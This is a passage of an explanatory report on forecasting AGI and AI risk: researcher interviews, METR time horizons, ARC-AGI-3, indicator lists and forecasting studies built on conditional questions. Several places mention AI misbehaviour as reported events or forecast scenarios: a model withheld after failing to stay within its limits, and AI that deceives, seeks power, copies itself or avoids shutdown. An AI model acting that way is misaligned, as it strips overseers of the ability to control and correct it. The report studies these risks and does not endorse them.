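The interviewers asked participants which milestones would indicate a rapid acceleration, and often what evidence would change their minds. Twenty-two interviews contain an answer. Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, from tools that speed up programming to systems that do research by themselves.

| Kind of milestone | Interviews | An example |
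|---|---|---|
| Coding, including long tasks done alone | 8 | 10,000 lines of code, all correct, which would be enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library |
| Existence proofs | 5 | A system trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost without human help, even if it can't do so reliably |
| Productivity growth | 3 | Companies no longer need researchers |
| Productivity uplift | 3 | AI makes researchers ten times as productive |
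| Best models kept internal | 2 | Companies stop releasing their most advanced systems, to keep a lead in research |

These counts show what came to mind in answer to an open question. A participant who never mentioned coding may still think it important.

The longer answers in an appendix vary a good deal in how easy they are to check. One PhD student would look for an AI system that proposes a new way of refining models after their initial training and shows that it works on a model of about 30 billion parameters. The student expected such contributions within one or two years. A researcher at a large technology company would take the idea of an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at an accelerating rate) more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. A startup founder would watch for models becoming less "spiky" (brilliant at mathematics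 but poor at creative writing, for example), because a system with large gaps might get stuck when improving itself. A researcher at a frontier company named the point at which nobody understands how a model works. That point would be hard to date because people already disagree about how well anyone understands current models.

Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on release expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or on governments. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected such models to be increasingly reserved for internal use, which does not match these results. Twelve participants said that a public release would help competitors, and ten said that companies would want the computing power for their own research. Ten gave companies'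 need for revenue and investors as a reason for public release.

### The divide between laboratories and universities

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research by steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. People therefore interpret the same milestone differently. Writing 10,000 lines of correct code is strong evidence that automated research is near if carrying out experiments is most of the job, but much weaker evidence if the scarce skill is knowing which experiment to run.

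Everyone interviewed from the frontier companies said that they regularly discuss AI that improves itself at work and that their employers encourage it. In universities, one PhD student said, raising the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher thought that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Other participants noted that believers choose to work at these companies, and that the companies need to impress investors.

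The interviews also covered red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when AI crosses them. Participants disagreed about whether these are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it was meant to catch. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that lines would be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. A former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

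### Code, research and secrecy a year later

AI systems have written far more than 10,000 lines of code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the company's own, and merged code can still contain errors. The professor who named this milestone wanted every line to be correct, and nobody has reported a test of that.

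More code has not brought a matching rise in finished software. In a study described by MIT Sloan (September 2026) in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, suggests one reason. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

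1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI does half of a researcher's work instantly, she becomes only twice as productive. To make her ten times as productive, the threshold one participant set, AI would have to do at least 90% of her work.

Kirgis and colleagues tested research without people in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they fit the distinction participants drew between carrying out research and having good judgement about it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make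 those ratings. The level is well short of research without people, but the rise took only six months.

Companies have also begun to hold back some of their best models, though not clearly for the reason participants expected. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra that October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. Withholding a model because it misbehaves is weaker evidence of a research lead than withholding it to get ahead of competitors. Outsiders may be unable to tell which reason applies, since the explanation comes from the company itself.

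### Measuring a forty-hour task

Four participants named the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. One company researcher assumed that the horizon was doubling every four months and guessed that it was five doublings away from 40 hours, which it would then reach in April or May 2027.

METR obtains the figure by giving the same tasks, mostly in software, to people and to AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original study, explains that METR paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. AI systems then attempt the tasks with no time limit, and METR fits a curve to each system's results. In simplified form the curve is

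P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

A system can still complete some tasks longer than its horizon, though a horizon is easy to misread as a cutoff. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply a *β* of about 0.58, which means that success declines very gently as tasks get longer. If the curve held that far, the model would still complete one in five tasks that take a person 52 hours. Anyone who names a 40-hour horizon as a warning sign therefore also has to give the success rate.

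To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. It had too few long tasks even for Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR did not believe the upper end. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, the model completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen. Longer tasks are unlikely to be easier in general, so this difference probably reflects the small number of tasks in each group. Adding more long tasks is expensive because skilled people would have to spend days on each one.

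The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that testing the same models on a larger set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the true figure was 16 hours in March, when METR tested the model, and the horizon kept doubling every four months, the best systems passed 40 hours in about August. They may have met this sign eight months ahead of the researcher's schedule, but nobody can confirm it because METR doesn't have the tasks needed to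 measure it.

### ARC-AGI-3

People can also dispute what a clear test result means. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems that people find easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a set of interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of the environments, but the best AI system at launch scored 0.5%.

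*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives two scores for the model from 3 September, 99.9% and 62.7%. They differ because of the harness, the software that feeds a model information and manages what it keeps in view. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed, and the lower one from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models fairly. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

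Chollet had taken the same position earlier, which suggests it was not an excuse made up after the event. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, he wrote that passing it did not amount to AGI. Later results support him. By February 2026 one model had scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, but a month later no system could do more than a tiny fraction of ARC-AGI-3, so models had passed ARC-AGI-2 without gaining a general ability to handle new problems.

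The speed of these results is harder to dismiss. Systems took about five years to do well on the first test, about one year on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to go from 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Companies now putting more effort into well-known tests may explain some of this speedup, but a forecaster who expected ARC-AGI-3 to remain difficult for years should still revise their forecast.

### Indicators to watch, and the case against trip wires

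Korinek lists indicators to watch, from research breakthroughs to financial markets, but does not specify what level of any of them would show that AGI is near. He says rising interest rates could be a sign, because investors who expect very fast growth should demand a higher return. He also thinks there is no substitute for using the systems oneself.

In early 2025, Steve Newman gave a more specific list in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He described a slow and a fast path to AGI, and listed what the public would see on the fast one. AI would get better at tasks without clear right answers, agents would work for hours on the open internet without falling for scams, ordinary firms would adopt them, and spending on data centres would keep multiplying. Each year would also bring at least one breakthrough as important as reasoning models, which work through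 a problem at length before answering. Newman wrote that if AGI was only a few years away, people should see major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Even on the fast path, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

Newman's list has the advantage that it can also be used to argue against a short timeline. He said that slow and unreliable progress on several indicators would be strong evidence that AGI was not near. So far the results are mixed. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up 77% on the year before. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms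 reporting any effect on profit had stayed at 37%. Whether Newman's requirement of a yearly breakthrough is met depends on what people agree to count as one. He thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders would be able to see it.

In April 2026 the research organisation RAND published a third list of indicators in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted most of it under human direction. It ties each indicator to a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question.

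| What to watch | The crux | State of things in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Are current methods enough for AGI? | Equal to experts on some tests, well below them on ARC-AGI-2 and hard mathematics |
| Share of AI research that AI does | Could AI greatly speed up its own development? | Large reported gains in productivity, with people still directing the research |
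| Productivity and adoption | How fast does a new capability change the economy? | Gains for some workers, nothing visible in aggregate statistics |
| Cost of training runs | Does more computing power still bring improvement? | $100 million to $1 billion per run |

A fifth indicator covers abilities that matter for national security, such as cyberattacks. The table shows how quickly such a list goes out of date, because its entry on ARC-AGI-2 is hard to reconcile with the 85% score that Sarma and colleagues themselves report in another chapter.

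Some researchers recommend that governments set triggers for reassessment. Two of their examples are an AI system completing a several-week software project alone, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume AGI is far away. But they caution against letting indicators set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute what each one means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

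The two pieces of advice are compatible, because a trigger can oblige officials to reconsider a plan without dictating what they decide. But officials who have only promised to reconsider can do so and leave the plan unchanged. The same history can therefore support the opposite conclusion, that policy perhaps stayed the same because nobody had committed to anything. Some companies have written thresholds into their safety policies for this reason.

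### Bad signs and moved goalposts

There are two common explanations for why people discount a sign they once called important. The sign may have been badly chosen, so that AI could meet it without being close to AGI. Or people may have given the evidence less weight because they disliked what it implied. The two cases look the same from outside, because in both people say that the sign meant less than they had expected.

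A sceptic who discounts a warning sign after a system meets it may have a good reason or may be moving the goalposts, and how the system met the sign can help show which. Sarma and colleagues describe a study of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options correctly 57% of the time. That suggests the model may have seen the questions in training, which would be a good reason to trust its score less. A sceptic can also check whether the ability carries over to new problems of the same kind. If it does, and the sceptic still discounts the result without giving a new reason, the sceptic has probably moved the goalposts.

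Etzioni cited the survival of his canaries as evidence that human-level AI was far away. By conservation of expected evidence, anyone who reasons this way must count a canary's death as at least some evidence that human-level AI is closer. But they can consistently treat its survival as strong evidence and its death as weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is near, and thinks a canary has a 95% chance of dying within some period if AGI is near and a 60% chance if it is not. Her probability falls to about 3% if the canary survives, but rises only to about 28% if it dies.

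Writing down those two probabilities before the event would settle most such arguments and show which enthusiasts call every high score decisive. Etzioni, Cremer and Whittlestone, Korinek, Newman and RAND all say what to watch for, and Field's participants say what would impress them, but none of them gives both probabilities for any sign.

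## How forecasters said they would update, before the events

In two studies released in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely certain events were and how far each event would move their forecast if it happened. Published lists of warning signs leave out these numbers. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Both studies concern the risk that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and they provide much less information about when AGI will arrive.

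### From an interview to a scored question

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for near-term questions whose answers would tell people the most about a distant outcome. The outcome they chose, which they call the ultimate question, was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They worked in six steps:

1. Interviewers spoke to 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee began by giving a probability for the ultimate question.
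2. The interviewee suggested events that might happen by 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would raise that probability a lot. After picking the best one, the interviewee said what the probability of extinction would be if it happened. This is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event has happened.
3. Assuming the chosen event had happened, the interviewee named another for 2050 and then one for 2070. The result is a branching diagram called a conditional tree. People who expected fast progress could choose earlier dates.
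4. A team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with exact criteria.
5. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and colleagues who knew the worried experts well ranked the questions on their behalf. The researchers used these ratings to select most of a shorter list of eleven, and added two popular questions from forecasting websites.
6. The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions. Eleven experts each answered a random few, so every question received only four to six expert answers.

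Anyone whose question proved to be among the most valuable won $1,000.

Step 4 changed some of the ideas. One interviewee imagined AI locking many people out of control of their own lives, for instance by blacklisting them, and society responding badly. The written question counts any of several events in one country by 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. These thresholds are easy to check, but the question omits society's bad response. An ordinary fraud-detection program at a group of large banks might also meet the first threshold, which would be little evidence of advanced AI.

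### What an answer is worth

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which is how far a person's belief should move, on average, once they learn the answer. Call the ultimate outcome *U* and the near-term event *c*. Participants gave three numbers: P(U), P(c) and P(U | c). Their probability of *U* if the event does not happen follows from those three:

P(U | not c) = (P(U) − P(U | c) × P(c)) / (1 − P(c))

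The size of a move from an old probability *p* to a new probability *q* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

KL(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

It is zero if the probability stays the same. The value of information is the average of the two possible moves, weighted by how likely each one is:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

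People who are almost certain about *U* have little left to learn, so their scores would always be tiny. To compare people fairly, the researchers divided each score by the most that person could possibly learn, which is the value of being told whether *U* itself will happen:

maximum = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

For example, one superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance and AI locking people out a 0.5% chance. If AI did lock people out, this forecaster would raise the probability of extinction to 10%.

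- If the event does not happen, the probability of extinction falls to (0.001 − 0.10 × 0.005) / 0.995, or about 0.05%.
- The move from 0.1% up to 10% has a size of 0.3666, and the move down to 0.05% has a size of 0.00015.
- The value of information is 0.005 × 0.3666 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.00198.
- The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is about 0.00791, so the question scores 25% of the maximum.

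By Bayes' rule, the same answers imply that this person gives the event a 50% chance if AI is going to cause extinction and about a 0.45% chance if it is not, a likelihood ratio of about 111. The event would therefore be extremely strong evidence, but the person is 99.5% confident they won't see it.

### The highest-scoring questions

On average, the experts gave extinction a 17% chance and the superforecasters 0.25%. The table shows each group's average score, as a percentage of the maximum, for the questions in either group's top five.

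| Question | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a million people, which nobody intended, and experts judge that the world's response did little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, or certain housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning (the method behind current AI) doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
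| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by gathering resources, copying itself or hacking | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts agree that a pathogen able to threaten extinction is possible and will probably be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on computing power is high, experts find alignment very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
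| No AI system is both highly capable and, by the available tests, aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| A machine outscores at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

These rankings are fragile. The 3.55% for the question about AI locking people out comes mostly from the 25% given by the superforecaster in the worked example. The other seven forecasters averaged about 0.5%. They thought the event more likely than the superforecaster did, but on average it would not have changed their estimate of extinction. One forecaster's very strong opinion also raised the ranking of the question about a million deaths. No difference between two questions within a group was statistically significant, and McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to put much weight on the ratings.

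The researchers labelled three of the questions warning shots. Two are in the table: AI locking people out and AI seeking power. The third is whether, by 2030, a leading laboratory or an inquiry will report that an AI system behaved deceptively. Experts gave that a 66% chance and would multiply their probability of extinction by only 1.1 if it happened. Superforecasters gave it 32% and would multiply theirs by 3.2. Such a report would therefore change the views of the sceptical superforecasters more than those of the experts, most of whom had already allowed for it. Experts would learn more from whether AI seeks power, partly because the absence of any such incident by 2050 would lower their average probability of extinction from 17% to about 10%.

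People can update in opposite directions on the same event. If there is no capable and aligned system by 2070, experts would raise their probability of extinction by half, but superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this to mean that nobody had built AGI, while the experts seem to have pictured AGI that nobody could control.

The researchers also compared the 13 interview questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two websites where anyone can make predictions, using the superforecasters' answers to supplementary questions. Nine of the interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among later questions, they were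 on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The least informative popular questions, about AI films and about language models playing chess, scored 0.00%.

This comparison probably favours the interviews, because the superforecasters' quick ratings helped select several of the interview questions, while the researchers chose the website questions mainly by popularity. People who write questions for those sites are also not usually looking for signs of extinction. But the most popular signs are not the ones that would change these forecasters' minds about danger. Questions about harm from AI made up 20% of the interview set and 7% of the website set, whereas questions about faster progress made up 36% and 48%.

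### Combining several events

Because warning signs rarely occur alone, the researchers asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of outcomes for four possible events: a million deaths, cheap pathogens, AI locking people out and AI seeking power. Seven replied. By then their average probability of extinction was 0.94%. They said they would multiply it by 10.7, to about 10%, if all four events happened, and by 0.3 if none did.

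The superforecasters say they would still put the chance of extinction at about one in ten after AI had killed a million people by accident, locked a large part of some country's population out of ordinary life and tried to gain power, and after experts had agreed that deadly pathogens would be cheap. That isn't necessarily unreasonable, since extinction is much more extreme than any of these four events. But it means these sceptics expect to stay below the experts' 17% even after all four, let alone after a single incident.

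### Sceptical and worried forecasters look for a crux

In April and May 2023, the institute's other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together eleven people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were worried about it. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others.

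The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Participants debated on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, most of them with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour each.

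The forecasts barely moved:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to pay attention. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. So some of the small convergence came from the news rather than the debate.

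In a survey at the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments in terms close to the other's own, so the disagreement did not come from a failure to listen. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong quickly, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger rests on theory. Worried participants said that alignment is unsolved, that progress is fast, and that commercial pressure makes laboratories careless.

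*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary on the EA Forum, reports that the best crux between sceptics and people worried about AI was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Either answer could bring the two sides closer. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. A negative answer would reassure the worried group, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

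Resolving the best crux question would bring sceptics and worried participants only slightly closer. For every pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the researchers calculated how much the gap between their forecasts should be expected to shrink once the question resolved. For the median pair, the expected gap fell from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

### Why no single event closed the gap

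Part of the reason is that conservation of expected evidence limits how often anyone can expect a large update. If a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, she can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that later evidence will raise her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for her whole 0.1%. In general, the chance that evidence will multiply someone's probability by *k* is at most 1/*k*. Someone who starts very low should therefore expect most evidence to leave her there, even if she is willing to change her mind.

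The 5% is also an average over futures in which the event happens and futures in which it does not, so an event that people think very unlikely scores poorly even if it would change their forecasts a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and keep them separate from cruxes. The superforecasters saw only a 6% chance of the event in the question about a million deaths, but on average they would multiply their probability of extinction by 23 if it happened. Many of the events that would signal AGI is near may be red flags. The low score of the best crux therefore does not rule out an event before 2030 that would greatly change sceptics' forecasts.

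Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may read "an AI resists being shut down" and picture a system defying a government. A sceptic may expect a harmless case that meets the criteria on a technicality, and so give a smaller update.

Most of the disagreement concerned developments after 2030. The two sides differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants reasoned from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps. An event before 2030 can't settle many of these disagreements.

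One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treat a change of mind by people they respect as a sign of important new evidence than that they simply follow the crowd. That is sensible for any one person, but if each sceptic waits to see what the other sceptics make of an event, they may all be slow to update, much as the students in the smoke experiment were slow to react.

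### What carries over to arrival dates

The rankings of particular questions do not apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Superforecasters gave a 53% chance that a machine would beat graduate students in the two-hour exam before 2040, and on average such a win would not change their probability of extinction. It would be much more informative to someone forecasting AGI's arrival.

The adversarial collaboration also shows that people can agree on when advanced AI is likely to arrive and still disagree on how dangerous it will be. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the two groups' estimates of the chance that this would end in catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The worried group's median date for AI displacing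 humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, though that date depends on how much power people give AI as well as on what AI can do.

The formula carries over because it works for any proposition that is true or false. The forecaster in the earlier example gave AGI within three years a 20% chance. She thought an AI system was four times as likely to complete a month-long research project without help if AGI was near, so that event scores about 16% of her maximum. A better chatbot is far more likely to make headlines, but she would expect it almost as strongly whether or not AGI was near, so it scores about 0.6%. By this measure, learning whether an AI system completes the project is worth nearly thirty times as much to her as learning whether the better chatbot appears.

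Timelines should also move more visibly than estimates of extinction. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance can expect to raise that by thirty points fairly often, whereas one who gives it 0.1% can't. If the same superforecasters seem unmoved about extinction after a striking result in AI, they may still have changed their view of when AGI will arrive, so anyone checking whether the result worked as a harbinger has to ask them about the date.

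Surveys that ask about dates have so far been less exact. The interviews by Field and colleagues come closest, but they collected milestones without probabilities, so nobody can compute a value of information from them.

### Whether people update as they said they would

All of this assumes that a conditional forecast predicts what a person will believe once the event has happened. McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not know whether people make such forecasts accurately, and that there was little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them. They proposed to test their results by surveying participants again once the 2030 questions had resolved. The participants' new probabilities of extinction could then be compared with those they had stated in advance.

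A weaker test is whether people give the same answer twice, and the superforecasters did poorly on it. They had rated most of the questions in the one-minute round about two months before the main survey. For questions resolving in 2030, the correlation between the two rounds was only 0.03. Every superforecaster gave the question on deep-learning revenue a zero in the quick round, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. The question about AI locking people out ranked first because one person scored it at 25%, and that person had earlier given the same wording 1.8%. Some of this instability must come from answering in a minute, and some questions changed wording between the rounds. For questions resolving in 2050 or later the correlation was 0.99, but one person's consistently extreme answer may explain much of that, since the lower-scoring questions had correlations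 of only 0.1 to 0.4.

Many participants also found the task hard. Their first answers often implied that an event and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all, which is impossible. The survey software flagged these errors and prompted participants to revise them, a check that people don't have when they react to real news.

Predicting how other people will update seems even harder. The colleagues who ranked questions on behalf of the worried experts knew that group well, but for the 2030 questions their rankings correlated strongly and negatively with the scores the experts then gave. The researchers had also included a question about AI systems that buy goods by themselves, picked at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings. The experts placed it second among the 2030 questions. Anyone who plans a public demonstration to persuade a particular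 audience should first ask that audience whether it would.

Two of seven superforecasters also made unplanned updates between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, roughly quadrupling their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs. A fourfold rise is larger than the average increase that superforecasters had said a case of AI deception would cause. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether events in those months caused the change or whether the participants had thought harder about the scenarios. If harder thinking caused it, the participants' earlier forecasts did not fully express what they believed, and their conditional forecasts may not have either.

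A proper test would have to allow for the details of real events. Suppose a forecaster says that an AI copying itself without permission would raise her probability from 1% to 3%. When it happens, she also learns which system did it, how easily the developers stopped it and what else happened that year, so ending at 2% or 5% would not show that she had mispredicted her update. But if she is consistent, her 3% should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after the event. Over many events, the differences between her predicted and actual updates should cancel out. She is overestimating her openness to evidence if she nearly always moves less than she said she would, and failing to imagine what the events would be like if she nearly always moves more.

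To run this test, researchers need many dated conditional forecasts on events that resolve soon. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried conditional trees on baseball games, whose outcomes are known within hours, though these results may not hold for AI. It has also posted its four most informative questions on Metaculus' public *Conditional Trees* (2024) page, where people can record conditional forecasts. The final question there closes in 2100.

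Even good conditional forecasts would leave out part of how people think. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that forecasters take the whole structure of someone else's reasoning and fill in their own probabilities to see what forecast results. This could reveal that two people disagree about which events are connected, which a list of separate conditional forecasts can miss. It could also help with events that nobody listed. The worried participant who went from 60% to 30% did so during a study designed to find out what would change his or her mind. Part of the reason was how the public and AI's leading figures had begun to talk about the danger.

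## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million users by the end of January 2023. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March. News of fission had at first reached mainly physicists, whereas officials, journalists and AI researchers all tried ChatGPT within the same few weeks. The episode is also unusually easy to measure, because researchers had surveyed the AI field a few months before ChatGPT's release and asked nearly the same questions a year later.

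### What people expected of language models

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI systems would score on several tests. The forecasters expected the best systems to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and 57% on MMLU, the test of expert knowledge, by June 2022. The best scores by then were about 50% and 68%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering, so they had underestimated language models in particular. Anyone who followed these results had a reason to shorten their AGI timeline before ChatGPT was released.

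A few people moved their forecasts earlier. In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, changed the date by which she gave even odds of transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

AI researchers in general had hardly changed their forecasts for human-level machine intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which they gave a 50% chance of it by 2060. Among the small group who had also answered a similar survey in 2016, the date had moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could easily be due to chance. They had become more optimistic about several near-term milestones over the same three years.

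### Why a chat window persuaded people

ChatGPT contained little new technology. OpenAI had published the main method in January 2022. Its staff first trained a language model on example answers that people had written. Other people then ranked several answers to the same request, and the staff trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second model rated highly. Users preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers had been able to pay to use similar models for most of 2022. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT was not particularly innovative. OpenAI's staff said its popularity had surprised them.

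With ChatGPT, people could ask about their own subject and judge the answer themselves, and getting a sensible reply took no skill. Readers of a paper have to trust the researchers' choice of test and examples. Many people already knew of conversation as a sign to watch for, from the Turing test or from lists like Etzioni's. People also knew that their colleagues had tried ChatGPT, which made advanced AI much less awkward to bring up at work. In this respect ChatGPT came closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had thought any AI result would, though people went on disputing what it meant.

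ChatGPT was weak evidence about AGI for people who had used the earlier models, because a better interface was likely whether or not AGI was near. People who had ignored language models since 2019 saw three years of progress at once. GPT-4 was stronger evidence for both groups. OpenAI reported that it scored in around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in around the bottom 10%. A later reanalysis put GPT-4's rank considerably lower, but still far above its predecessor's.

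### The surveys before and after

AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, and Yudkowsky took his figures about inconsistent forecasts from that survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a repeat of the survey, which ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022. The organisers wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 17% replied. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published at six venues instead of two, and 15% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results.

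Both surveys defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider whether this was feasible, ignore whether anyone would adopt it, and assume that science continued without major disruption. A separate group estimated when machines could do every occupation.

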